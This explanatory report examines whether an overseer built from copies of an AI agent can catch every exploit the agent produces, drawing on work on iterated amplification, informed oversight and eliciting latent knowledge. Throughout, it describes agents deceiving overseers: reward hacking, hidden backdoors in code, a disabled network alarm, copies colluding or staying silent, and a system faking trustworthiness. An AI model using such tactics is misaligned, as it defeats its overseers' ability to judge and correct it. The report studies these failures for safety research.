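# Can an overseer built from copies of an AI agent recognize every exploit the agent can produce?

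## What the question asks

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work people cannot reliably judge by themselves. To train a system on a task, a developer needs some way to score its attempts. A short program can score a board game, and a person can check labels on photographs. But *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform these tasks or take in enough of the material to tell whether a machine performed them well.

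In one family of proposals, a human judge scores the output of an AI system (the agent) after consulting copies of the same system, which can read what the judge has no time to read and look for mistakes. The judge and the copies together make up an amplified overseer. The judge's abilities then grow along with the agent's. According to the symmetry argument (a name used in this report), the copies can recognize any deceptive output the agent can produce because they have the same abilities as the agent.

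### Agents that seek approval

The proposals go back to *Approval directed agents*, a December 2014 article by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the explanatory website Arbital. Christiano imagined a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most discussions of AI risk had assumed a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action best brings about some outcome. If Arthur played chess, it would choose the move it expected Hugh to rate highest, even if another move were more likely to win.

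That makes Arthur easier to control but also limits it. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so its decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two allows. Much therefore depends on making Hugh a better judge. Hugh could think about each decision for longer than anyone who had to act on it, or rate small internal steps instead of finished plans. Hugh could also use many assistants, possibly including Arthur.

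Later that month Christiano turned this last possibility into a bootstrapping scheme. A weak overseer can supervise a slightly smarter agent by thinking for a long time, and that agent can help supervise one that is slightly smarter still. An action's rating is whatever Hugh would say if asked, and Hugh may consult Arthur before answering. Arthur is approval-directed when advising too, so it offers the advice Hugh would rate highest, and Hugh may consult Arthur again when rating that advice. In principle this regress never ends, but the developers would ask Hugh about only a sample of actions and train a model to predict the ratings. Arthur would start as a poor assistant and improve as the ratings accumulated. An obvious weakness of the scheme is that Hugh also has to judge Arthur's advice.

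Iterated amplification, the training method in the 2018 paper, has the same structure. A human H receives a question and asks a smaller question that would help answer it. A copy of the agent X answers, H asks another, and after a fixed number of these questions H answers the original one. The developers train X to predict the answers that H and the copies reach together, then repeat the process with copies of the improved X. At first X answers at random and H has to work out the answers alone, but as X improves, H mostly coordinates the copies. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, H might have one copy estimate costs and another search each design for risks. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network,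 and it learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. However, they used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real tasks in this way.

In those experiments X only imitated the judge and the copies. The paper anticipated that many important applications would instead use them to define a reward for X to maximize. Evan Hubinger discussed this variant as approval-based amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Unlike an agent that only imitates, one that maximizes approval gains by impressing its judge, and Hubinger warned that the training "directly incentivizes" it to fool the human. He also thought the same training might teach the agent to supply more helpful information, which would make the assisted human a better overseer. This report's question is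 mainly about this variant, because here the agent has a reason to look for the overseer's mistakes.

### What counts as an exploit

Let x be the input the agent receives, such as a question or a programming task, and let y be its output. The overseer gives the output a score, B(x, y). The output's true value, by the standard the overseer is meant to apply, is U(x, y). An exploit is an output for which B is high and U is low. The letters B and U follow *informed oversight*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong.

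Machine learning researchers know the same thing as a form of reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward hacking that takes several steps from reward hacking that takes one. Its training method scores each step by how useful an overseer expects it to be, not by what happens afterward. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. The new method did not, because it no longer rewarded the model at the first step for making the second step easier. But the method cannot help with a single bad action that gets a high score anyway. The paper's example is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe instead of what is true.

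The timing of the overseer's judgment also matters. An agent that maximizes the rating a person will eventually give has a reason to manipulate that person in the meantime. An approval-directed agent submits its plans to the overseer as the overseer is now, and someone not yet brainwashed would give a low rating to a plan to brainwash them. Steven Byrnes credits this point to the researcher Abram Demski in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post that rejects iterated amplification as a dead end but tries to keep the approval idea. Judging plans in advance rules out those the overseer can see are manipulative, but not outputs whose flaws the overseer misses. Christiano acknowledged in the 2014 essay on Arbital that the overseer might rate an action highly because of a failure to understand it, and that an agent maximizing the overseer's approval might find that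 action and take it. He suggested making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed as well, so that it would never look for such errors.

Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, suggests how much the standard U should demand. It says that to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it, the overseer needs to know everything the system knows, "and nothing more". By that standard, a sensible gamble that turns out badly is not an exploit. An action is an exploit if the agent had the information to see that it was bad but the overseer still scored it highly.

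An overseer could avoid exploits by giving every output a low score, but it would be useless. The question is interesting only for an overseer that still gives good work a high score.

### Producing, locating, confirming and certifying

Suppose the task is to write a program that stores files uploaded by the public. The agent delivers 20,000 lines of code that work in every demonstration, but one routine copies the uploaded file's name into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the name's length. An attacker who sends a long enough name can overwrite the adjacent memory and take control of the machine. The program is an exploit if the overseer scores it highly.

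The agent produces the exploit by writing a program that contains the hole and still earns the high score. If the agent put the hole there on purpose, it knows where to look. But it may instead have tried many versions and kept the one that scored best, in which case perhaps nobody knows the hole exists.

Locating means looking for a problem without any hint. The reviewer has to search 20,000 lines that could be wrong in thousands of places, and doesn't know whether anything is wrong at all.

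Confirming a flaw is much less work than finding it. If someone tells the reviewer to upload a file with a 300-character name, the reviewer can do so, see the program crash, and confirm the flaw in a minute, even though they might never have found the routine alone. The 300-character name is a witness, a short piece of information that makes a flaw (or a merit) quick to confirm.

Certifying the program means establishing that it has no holes. One long file name is enough to prove that a hole exists, but a certificate has to cover every file anyone could send, so the reviewer needs an argument about the whole program. Finding no hole after a week of searching is not enough, however many harmless uploads the reviewer has tried.

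The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives a more everyday example. You arrive at a large party and wonder whether you know anyone there. If the host says that you must know Rose, in the corner by the dessert tray, you can confirm it with a glance. Without that hint, you have to check the guests one by one. The only way to be sure that you know nobody there is to check every guest.

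Copies of the agent can help a human judge find flaws. If a copy finds one, it can hand over a witness, and the human can confirm the flaw without trusting the copy. But if the copy reports that it found nothing, the human has only its word. Some flaws also have no convenient witness, so no one can confirm them by uploading a file. Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, worried about ideas that sound compelling, win approval and turn out to be bad only after a very long time.

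### Every output the agent could choose

The claim that an overseer recognizes every exploit means that, for every input x and every output y the agent could produce for x, B(x, y) is low whenever U(x, y) is low. One exception makes the claim false, though an overseer with a few rare exceptions might still be good enough for many purposes.

Evaluators usually show the overseer a collection of flawed programs and report the share it catches, rather than whether it can recognize every exploit. If an overseer catches 99% of flawed programs and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that it misses at least one of 500 is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. An overseer that catches 99.9% reaches the same figure at about 5,000 programs. The agent won't necessarily submit a missed program, since an honest one may score higher. But if a missed program has the highest score of all those the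 agent considers, an agent that maximizes the score will choose it, however rare such programs are in the evaluator's collection.

Selection therefore changes which mistakes the overseer has to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out safety research, optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes may then be a poor estimate of the rate for mistakes that remain after training.

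The words "the agent can produce" also matter. For any given overseer, some possible text would almost certainly mislead it, and even a stupid agent would find that text if it could search for long enough. To have a chance of being true, the claim must specify how much searching the agent may do and, in fairness, how much work the copies may do in response. If the agent spent a year of computation on one output and each copy had a minute to check it, the result would depend more on the difference in computation than on whether copies of an agent can recognize its exploits.

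### Witnesses, NP and one-way functions

Computer scientists have precise terms for the difference between checking an answer and finding one. They call a procedure quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, so doubling the input might make it take four or eight times as long. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a witness that is quick to check. "Is there a file name, up to a certain length, that makes this program overwrite its memory within a certain number of steps?" is such a question, and the file name is the witness. Membership in NP doesn't depend on how long it takes to find the witness. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP can be answered quickly, and it remains open.

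The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every no answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. "Is this program free of such file names?" is one of them, because a single bad file name proves that the answer is no. Certifying the program means proving that the answer is yes. Particular programs can have short proofs of safety, but nobody knows whether every yes answer to a co-NP question has a short proof, and most researchers doubt it.

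A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a randomly chosen input, finding any input that produces that output is infeasible. No one has proved that such functions exist (a proof would also show that P and NP differ), but cryptographers rely on several candidates. One is SHA-256, which turns a string of any length into a scrambled string of 256 bits.

The LessWrong page *informed oversight* gives a small example of an exploit using the hash function SHA-256. The overseer wants random strings, and counts a string as bad if it is the SHA-256 output of 111 followed by some short string x. The agent can make a bad string by picking an x, putting 111 in front and applying the function once. The result looks like any other random string. If the agent reveals x, the overseer can repeat the computation and immediately confirm that the string is bad. If the agent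 doesn't reveal x, and there are too many possible values to try them all, the overseer cannot tell the bad string from a good one, even if it is smarter than the agent.

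## The argument that copies can catch whatever the agent finds

An overseer judging a SHA-256 output has only the string to examine. A copy judging the agent's output also has the agent's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network responds), so in principle it can reason in the same way. To exploit the overseer on purpose, the agent has to work out that an output is bad and that it will get a high score anyway. According to the symmetry argument, a copy can reach the same conclusion and tell the judge.

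The copies even have some advantages over the agent. The agent has to search many possible outputs for one that will fool the overseer, but the copies only have to examine the output it submits. The developers can also run many copies and let each one think for longer than the agent did. If they score only one action in a thousand, they can spend a thousand times as much computation judging that action as the agent spent choosing it, and judging will still take no more computation in total than acting.

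The copies also improve whenever the agent does. A capable enough agent will eventually outgrow a person working alone, or a scoring program that the developers trained once and then froze, because neither improves along with it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that probably no reward function anyone could build would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the agent.

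Nor do the copies have to find every flaw. By Christiano's standard for an exploit, they only have to know what the agent knew.

### Two perfect Bayesians

In his February 2016 post *Adequate oversight*, Christiano worked out an ideal case in which the agent and the overseer are both perfect Bayesians. They assign a probability to every way the world might be, update those probabilities correctly on new evidence, and never make a mistake in reasoning. The overseer's evidence is strictly finer than the agent's, meaning the overseer can tell apart any two situations the agent can, and some the agent cannot.

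U(a) is again the true value of an action a. Let E¹ be the agent's evidence and E⁰ the overseer's. The overseer scores the action at its expected value given E⁰, written 𝔼⁰[U(a) | E⁰]. The agent doesn't know E⁰, so it cannot be sure what the score will be. But it can go through everything the overseer might know, work out the score in each case, and weight each score by its probability:

expected score of a = Σ 𝔼⁰[U(a) | E⁰] · P¹(E⁰ | E¹)

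The sum covers every possible E⁰, and P¹ stands for the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent and the overseer had the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Then the agent would agree with the overseer's estimate if it saw the overseer's evidence. Because E⁰ contains everything in E¹, the average of these better-informed estimates is the agent's own estimate, 𝔼¹[U(a) | E¹]. (For the same reason, if you trust a well-informed friend's forecasts completely, your best guess at the friend's forecast is your own forecast.) The action with the highest expected score is therefore the one the agent believes is best, so an agent that wants only approval will make a good-faith effort.

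For example, suppose an agent that runs a website has to decide whether to rewrite a slow component or keep the old one. The world is in one of four equally likely states, and the value of each choice depends on which:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the component | 20 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep the old one | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The overseer can tell all four worlds apart, but the agent can tell only whether it is in one of worlds 1 and 2 or one of worlds 3 and 4. In worlds 1 and 2, the agent expects a rewrite of the component to score 10 on average, compared with 6 for keeping the old one, so it rewrites the component. In worlds 3 and 4, the rewrite's expected score is only 3, so the agent keeps the old one. It would make the same choices if it cared only about the website. In world 2 the rewrite turns out to be worthless and the overseer gives it 0, but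 rewriting was still a reasonable choice given what the agent knew.

If their evidence is swapped, the agent can tell all four worlds apart and the overseer knows only which pair they are in. In world 2, the agent knows that the rewrite is worthless. The overseer considers world 1 equally likely, so it gives the rewrite 10. The agent chooses the rewrite over the old component, which would score 6. The world, the action and the result are the same as before, but this time the action is an exploit.

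An exploit is also possible when each side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the agent again knows only which pair it is in, while the overseer knows only whether the world's number is odd or even. In world 3, the agent knows that the rewrite is worth 3 on average and that the overseer will give it 11 if the number is odd (the average of 20 and 2) and 2 if it is even (the average of 0 and 4). The agent therefore expects the overseer to give the rewrite 6.5 on average, so it chooses the rewrite even though it expects the old component to be twice as valuable. Giving the overseer more facts helps only if those facts include the ones the agent is using.

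The LessWrong page *informed oversight* sets a looser condition, that the overseer's score be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent, meaning the agent cannot predict whether the score is too high or too low. Share prices are roughly efficient relative to most investors, who may be sure that some prices are wrong but cannot say which are too high. An overseer can be ignorant of a great deal and still meet this condition if the agent cannot exploit that ignorance.

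Christiano later tried to define the kind of overseer the argument needs. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he called a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose an overseer with this property scores one action above another, and the agent takes the higher-scoring one. Anyone who trusts the overseer's judgment over the agent's and their own must then agree that the agent chose well. Christiano believes that the safety of iterated amplification depends largely on whether an idealized tree of people, each consulting further people, has this property.

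### One model in two roles

Christiano defended a version of the argument for real neural networks, which are not perfect Bayesians, in a December 2022 written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. In his simplest version, a planner and a supervisor are two parts of the same network. The planner proposes actions, and its reward is a human's rating of their likely consequences. The supervisor answers the human's questions about those consequences, such as how turning on a machine will affect the temperature in a room. Its reward depends on how accurate the human judges its answers to be after questioning it further. Training shapes the network's internals to serve both roles.

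Both parts also learn from the same data. If the planner proposes using a calculator, the supervisor first helps the human judge whether that is a good idea, and then both parts receive the result. Christiano required only that the supervisor's answers be at least as accurate as the beliefs implicit in the planner's choices. He didn't expect it to predict everything correctly.

Alfour described a way this might fail. In his example, the supervisor can help a human evaluate plans that reach up to a day ahead. The planner then gains the ability to plan years ahead and recommends a plan that does its damage much later, and the human approves it. Christiano replied that the example left out the important step of how the planner gained this ability. It had never carried out a plan lasting years, so it must have learned to make one in some other way, perhaps by deduction or by taking a procedure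 that worked over a few steps and repeating it for many more. He saw no reason why the supervisor couldn't learn to evaluate long plans in the same way, and asked Alfour for a mechanism that would help only the planner.

Alfour suggested training a system on harder and harder real-world tasks until it could devise new ways of thinking without storing them in its weights. The training objective would shape these methods less than the system's own interactions with the world would. When asked for details, he described a model that searches the internet for teaching techniques and tries ten, of which only the last works. Christiano answered that this wouldn't favor the planner, because the supervisor would learn from the same ten experiments and could use the technique to understand the planner's proposals.

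Alfour mainly worried that the planner would become part of something larger. It might keep notes, use tools or build a successor, and less and less of the relevant thinking would happen inside the network it shares with the supervisor. Christiano thought this mostly moved the problem to another AI. If an AI is hard to make safe because it will build a second AI that is hard to make safe, someone still has to explain why the second one is. But he conceded that a network with only pencil and paper can think in ways the network alone cannot. Such a system could disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact."

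They ran out of time before settling how much this mattered. Alfour had not found a way for training to improve the planner without also improving the supervisor, so Christiano's challenge on that point remained unanswered. The concession is more serious for the symmetry argument, because a copy of the network cannot report a plan that the network doesn't represent.

### What the copies need

The argument works only if the copies can use the agent's knowledge, see what it saw, think long enough about the output it chose, and report what they find. The judge must also be able to follow what they report.

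A copy with the same weights as the agent may be unable to use the same knowledge, because a network may draw on a fact when it plans but not when it answers questions. Christiano told Alfour that he was most focused on these cases. He saw a reason for hope in the fact that training could always produce a supervisor that reports the planner's beliefs, so it would produce a different one only if that one scored better.

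Unfortunately, something else might. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano's research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had considered an AI that predicts what a security camera will show. The AI knows that someone has tampered with the camera, although the picture looks normal, and the developers want to train it to report such facts. Christiano explained in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that they hope for "direct translation" of the AI's beliefs into human terms but may get a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the same observations. If the people scoring the answers believe the picture, they will mark the simulator right and the direct translation wrong.

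A copy can also lack information the agent had. If the agent spent an hour reading web pages before it wrote a program, a copy that sees only the program may not know what the agent learned from those pages about the server the program will run on. The developers can give the copies a complete record of what the agent read, but then the copies need time to read it.

Even copies that have the whole record may not have enough time to find the flaw. The agent may have spent its hour on the routine that handles file names, while a copy with an hour to review all 20,000 lines can give that routine only a few seconds. The thousandfold budget would solve this problem only if the developers are willing to pay for it and the copies can find the flaw by thinking longer.

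The judge may not understand a correct report. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared people looking at a much smarter AI's plans to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics involved. But they could build one and feel the air, so a copy that can suggest a quick test doesn't have to teach the judge the underlying theory. There is no such test for the slow-acting harms that Hubinger worried about.

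Even if all these premises hold, the argument applies only to exploits the agent knows about. If a certain phrase leads the judge to give higher scores, training may teach the agent to use it even though nothing in the agent's reasoning marks it as a trick. The copies would have to discover the effect from scratch, like any other investigator. Training usually changes a network in small steps, so the overseer could compare successive versions to look for when the habit appeared.

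### Whether a copy would report a flaw

The human simulator is a failure of ability, because the part of the network that answers questions never learned to put the relevant knowledge into words. A copy might also be able to explain a flaw and choose not to. Christiano listed this kind of danger separately in the discussion with Alfour. He said AI assistants were meant to fix poor evaluations, but training might also produce a model that earns high rewards only so it can pursue its own aims later. Copies of such a model would share those aims.

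In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently intelligent systems set to check one another can probably behave as a single agent. He imagined one AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and a second that checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, even without knowing what the checker wants. Yudkowsky specified that the checker must be able to verify this commitment, which rules out human-level AIs. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. A superhuman checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but the people in charge cannot.

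Copies might not even need a bargain. Yudkowsky's two AIs want different things, but if an agent wants staples, its copies presumably want staples too, and they may approve a plan because it produces more staples. If instead each copy cares only about its own reward, it gains nothing by helping the agent score well, and it will report the flaw if it is rewarded for doing so.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that most realistic proposals do not have to rely on AI systems' incentives. Developers can instead use training to keep searching until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if the AIs want to cooperate with one another and this kind of selection fails to produce good critics. Christiano also doubted that early AIs would make deals by reading one another's code.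 He thought they would probably be so messy that they could understand each other only by watching behavior and using the same kinds of tools people use.

Selection is a good way to get copies to report flaws that someone else can confirm or already knows about. The developers can reward a copy for each flaw the judge confirms, and they can plant flaws in some programs to see whether the copies report them. A copy that stays silent about a planted flaw loses reward, so training makes silence less common. But training cannot punish silence about a flaw that nobody else discovers. If a copy can tell the planted flaws from the agent's own, it can report every planted one and still let the agent's exploits through.

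Adding copies helps less than adding human inspectors would, because copies with the same weights and instructions are likely to make the same decision, whereas one honest inspector among twenty can expose a fraud. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argued that collusion gets harder as the participants differ more in their capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles. Developers can give copies different roles, and can vary their situations by showing them different parts of the work or by running one copy many times with altered inputs, but they cannot make copies differ much in what they learned in training. Developers worried about collusion would do better to include some checkers that are not copies, although those might lack the abilities that made copies attractive.

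### An agent that searches before it chooses

Christiano himself identified a way the argument can fail even if the copies are completely honest. If an agent searches for arguments about many actions and then picks the action it found a good argument for, it will almost surely know more about that action than its overseer does, even if the overseer is smarter.

Suppose that 1,000 lines of thought bear on each action. The agent follows ten of them for each action it considers, and the overseer follows 100 for the action the agent submits. For an action picked at random, the overseer will know ten times as much as the agent. But the agent keeps considering actions until one of its ten lines of thought turns up something decisive, and then submits that action. If the overseer chooses its 100 lines at random, they include the decisive one only a tenth of the time. The rest of the time, the agent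 knows something important about the action that the overseer has missed. If the agent found a reason the action will score well but turn out badly, the action is an exploit.

This failure can't occur in the model with two perfect Bayesians, because a perfect Bayesian draws every conclusion from its evidence at once, without searching. A real agent learns things by thinking, and what it learns depends partly on which ideas it happens to consider. A copy with the same weights may tend toward some of the same ideas, but if it starts from different random choices, it can easily explore others. For example, an agent that copied a painting from one book in a large library knows which book it used, but a copy of the agent that is shown only the painting would have to search the library for it.

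## What the agent learned while searching

Christiano had described this problem in March 2016 under the name informed oversight. In his example, a developer wants an agent to produce an original painting, and an overseer smarter than the agent scores the result. The overseer can see whether the painting is skillful, but its originality depends on how the agent made it. An agent that copies an obscure masterpiece may score higher than it would with its own work.

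A smarter overseer can compare the painting with each possible source faster and more accurately, but a collection of ten million pictures still requires up to ten million comparisons. An image search engine would catch an exact copy, but it might miss one that kept the composition but changed the figures and colors.

If the overseer knew which picture the agent had started from, it could compare that picture with the agent's output and decide in seconds. Informed oversight means judging an output while knowing everything relevant that the agent knew when choosing it. The ideal Bayesian overseer is assumed to know all this, but a real overseer has to find it out.

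### Counting the work

Christiano also made a small mathematical model of the problem, in which we can count the steps each side needs. The model uses an oracle, O, a black box that takes a string of bits and returns another. Anyone can query it, but nobody can look inside or run it backward. Suppose its inputs and outputs are 100 bits long. The agent receives a 10-bit string x and has to find a string y for which O(y) begins with x.

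The oracle's outputs look random, so the honest method is to try one y after another. Each y has a 1 in 2^10 (1,024) chance of working, so the agent needs about a thousand queries to find one that does. The overseer needs only one query to check the result.

The oracle also gives the agent a shortcut. The agent can pick any 80-bit string z, write x after it twice, and submit y = O(zxx). The oracle's construction guarantees that this y passes the test, so the agent needs only one query. But under the standard U, any y of this form is worthless, as a copied painting would be.

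In the report's terms, the work divides up as follows:

| Task | Queries to the oracle |
|---|---|
| Producing an honest answer | about 2^10 |
| Producing an exploit | 1 |
| Checking that an answer passes the test | 1 |
| Confirming an exploit, given z | 1 |
| Locating z without a hint | up to 2^80 |
| Certifying that no z exists | 2^80 |

At a billion queries a second, trying every z would take about 38 million years. Even an overseer with a billion times as many queries as the honest agent would have only about one chance in a trillion of finding the right one. In practice, the overseer has to give the honest answer and the exploit the same score.

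Training then favors the exploit. If the agent can make at most 100 queries, honest search succeeds about 9% of the time, while the exploit always succeeds.

If the overseer asks a copy of the agent for help, the copy will know about the shortcut because it has the same weights, and may even know that it would have used the shortcut itself. But the agent picked z at random, and a copy that picks its own z will almost certainly pick a different one, so it doesn't know whether a particular answer used the shortcut. The copy can tell the judge that agents like itself cheat 90% of the time, which is useful to know before deploying one. But it would give the same warning about every answer, honest or not, so the warning cannot help the judge reward honest answers over exploits.

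An honest search will also find a worthless y by accident about once in a thousand successes. That isn't an exploit by Christiano's standard, because the agent had no way to know that y was worthless.

The model is deliberately extreme. The oracle gives no clues, so a reviewer who has tried half of all possible strings knows nothing about the other half. Real paintings and programs usually contain clues, such as a brushstroke that doesn't fit or a routine that serves no purpose. Hidden messages and one-way functions are the closest real cases to the model. The model shows that greater intelligence and more computation do not guarantee informed oversight, but it does not show how often an agent will find a trick this well hidden.

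### Getting the agent to reveal it

Sometimes the agent benefits from sharing what it knows. The page *informed oversight* gives the example of an agent that fills in part of a sudoku grid, where the entries are good only if they belong to a complete solution. An overseer who solves the puzzle independently may find a different solution and still not know whether the agent's entries are good. But the agent can earn the reward by showing the overseer its completed grid, which the overseer can check in a minute.

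In the oracle model, revealing the witness z would lower the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to keep it secret. A commenter on the same page asks how to elicit such "negative arguments", since realistic decisions will have many arguments on both sides. Taylor (2016) listed informed oversight as one of eight research topics and described it as the problem of training a system to take actions that help its overseer assess it accurately. Christiano considered several remedies and found none satisfactory.

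The most direct way to find out what the agent learned while searching is to read its computation. This works perfectly in the oracle model. A log of the agent's queries would include zxx, and the overseer could repeat that query and see that it returns y. Without a log, the developers could run the agent again with the same weights, input and random choices, and this copy would repeat the whole search, including the choice of z.

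Rerunning a neural network produces the same billions of multiplications rather than a list of queries, and someone still has to work out which multiplications amount to copying a picture. Christiano thought the overseer could check what an agent had looked at if the agent kept its notes in a separate memory. But if the weights had memorized features of particular paintings, he expected the overseer to need new techniques, and he wasn't sure that a general method existed. *Informed oversight* raises the related objection that this remedy requires the overseer to understand the agent's mental architecture, and calls for a solution that assumes less.

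Alternatively, the developers could train a separate model to explain the agent's outputs to the overseer. If this explainer sees only the output, it has to do the same search through 2^80 strings. If it also sees the agent's internal computation, it has to learn to interpret that computation, and the developers can't independently check whether it has missed something.

The agent already has the information, so the developers might reward it for explaining its output. The reward could be the sum of the overseer's approval and a measure of how informative the explanation is. Suppose that an answer that looks honest earns 1 point of approval, an exposed exploit earns 0, and revealing z earns a bonus. Honest work is then never the agent's best choice, whatever the size of the bonus. If the bonus is more than 1 point, the agent does best to cheat and confess. If it is less, the agent does best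 to cheat and say nothing, which earns as much as honest work with a thousandth of the effort.

Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, tried to repair this scheme by giving the overseer a memory. The overseer uses all earlier explanations to score each action before reading the agent's explanation of it. It then rewards the explanation only if it contains something new. An agent that discovers a deceptive action therefore does best to take it and explain it, because it gets both rewards. If it tries the same trick again, the overseer recognizes it and rewards neither the action nor the explanation. Each action is a separate episode, so the agent loses nothing by revealing the trick.

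This could work well for the file-storage program. An agent that explains one missing length check teaches the overseer to look for others, and that whole class of exploits no longer earns the agent reward. But in the oracle model, learning one z gives no information about the next. Saunders acknowledged that the repair fails if explanations don't generalize, and gave two further caveats. The agent may be able to carry out a deception for some time before it can explain it well. Training would also be difficult, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once.

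Developers could also stop the agent from choosing actions for the sake of the confession by separating the two rewards during training. A network learns from gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight to raise the reward. The developers could let approval adjust only the part that chooses actions and informativeness adjust only the part that explains them. The agent would then gain nothing by cheating in order to confess. But nothing would train the first part to keep a record that the second could use. It could discard z as soon as it had y without losing approval, which would leave the explaining part with nothing to report.

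A different approach accepts that the overseer will almost never catch an exploit. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes finding any method that detects forbidden actions with some probability, however small, and making the penalty inversely proportional to that probability. It quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. In the oracle model, the overseer could guess one z for each answer and impose a penalty of more than 2^80 points if the guess was right. This would deter an agent that understood the rule and calculated its expected reward. But an agent that learns only from the rewards it receives would learn nothing from the penalty, because even over a trillion attempts it would have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever being penalized.

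### Refusing what the overseer cannot explain

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested a simpler policy in an online discussion of Christiano's ideas about designing rewards. The overseer could give a low rating to any action whose reasons it cannot follow. This would limit the agent to what the overseer understands, but later rounds of amplification would produce an overseer that understands more.

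Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought intelligent behavior might depend heavily on such actions. An overseer that rejected them all would train a much less useful agent. Amplification might eventually make the reasons clear, but by then a more capable agent would have found new actions that work for even more complicated reasons. Rejecting every action the overseer can't explain might be safe, but developers who didn't do this would build more capable systems.

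Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve an action because it had worked before, without knowing why it worked. Christiano answered that the agent might know something about the success that the overseer didn't. Suppose an agent has to protect a network from attack, and its developers reward it when they see no sign of one. The agent searches for actions that will lead them to conclude nobody attacked, and one such action is to disable the alarm. The developers' records will then show a long period without attacks. They could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not notice an attack, because a harmful sequence of bits can look harmless to someone who doesn't know what it does.

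Dai also pointed out that in iterated amplification the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computation. In the oracle model, these advantages don't help, because the agent generates the crucial information itself. In reply, Christiano discussed another source of information, the agent's training. As training adjusts the network's weights over a huge number of examples, the network acquires facts and skills that nobody wrote down. The overseer can look through the same examples, but it isn't guaranteed to learn everything the network did.

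### Knowledge in the weights

Copies are much better equipped than human reviewers to handle this kind of knowledge, because their weights contain it too. If the agent has learned from millions of programs that a certain library fails when two users save a file at once, its copies have also learned this, whereas a human reviewer might need years to discover it.

But a copy may not be able to use that knowledge when it judges. An agent that memorized a painting during training might reproduce its composition without any internal step that recalls the source. A copy asked whether the new painting is original may then sincerely answer yes. A songwriter can likewise reuse a melody heard years earlier and believe it is new.

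In *Inaccessible information*, Christiano describes a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. To predict well, the model might represent Alice's thoughts in detail, yet be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Developers can train the predictions by comparing them with what Alice says, but they have no record of her thoughts to check the model's answers against. They could access the model's knowledge indirectly by asking what Alice would say in various situations. Similarly, an overseer could ask copies of the agent to predict the results of particular tests on a program, as well as whether the program is safe.

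Dai worried that informed oversight would require the overseer to reverse-engineer the whole network. If so, training an agent this way would amount to programming it by hand, through small changes from a random starting point, and would struggle to compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano answered that the overseer has to know the facts the network has learned, but not how every part of the network works. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running the procedure is much easier than designing a good line by hand, but he thought the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

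The overseer can also trust a method because of its track record. Christiano discussed the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was known for stating theorems without proving them. If Ramanujan's intuitions turn out to be right whenever someone finds a proof, it is reasonable to give them weight when nobody has. Dai objected that a method would have the same record if it were right only in the cases people can check. Christiano thought that this would probably not be catastrophic unless the method was using the unchecked cases to pursue some aim of its own. A system that gave true answers to earn trust and exploit it later would appear to have a perfect track record, so the overseer would have to know what was happening inside the system.

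Christiano's definition of universality covers every belief that one could reasonably attribute to the agent's computation, including beliefs it never states. One of his examples is a computation that simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. The simulation contains a great deal of information about them, although no part of it is labeled "Alice". To use that information, the overseer has to find a rule that connects arrangements of atoms to people. Christiano hoped that finding the rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

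Christiano also considered overseers whose AI assistants are trained jointly with the agent and share its weights and internal activity. These assistants would have even better access to the agent's knowledge than copies that see only its output. This may make informed oversight easier, but he thought that no such design was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

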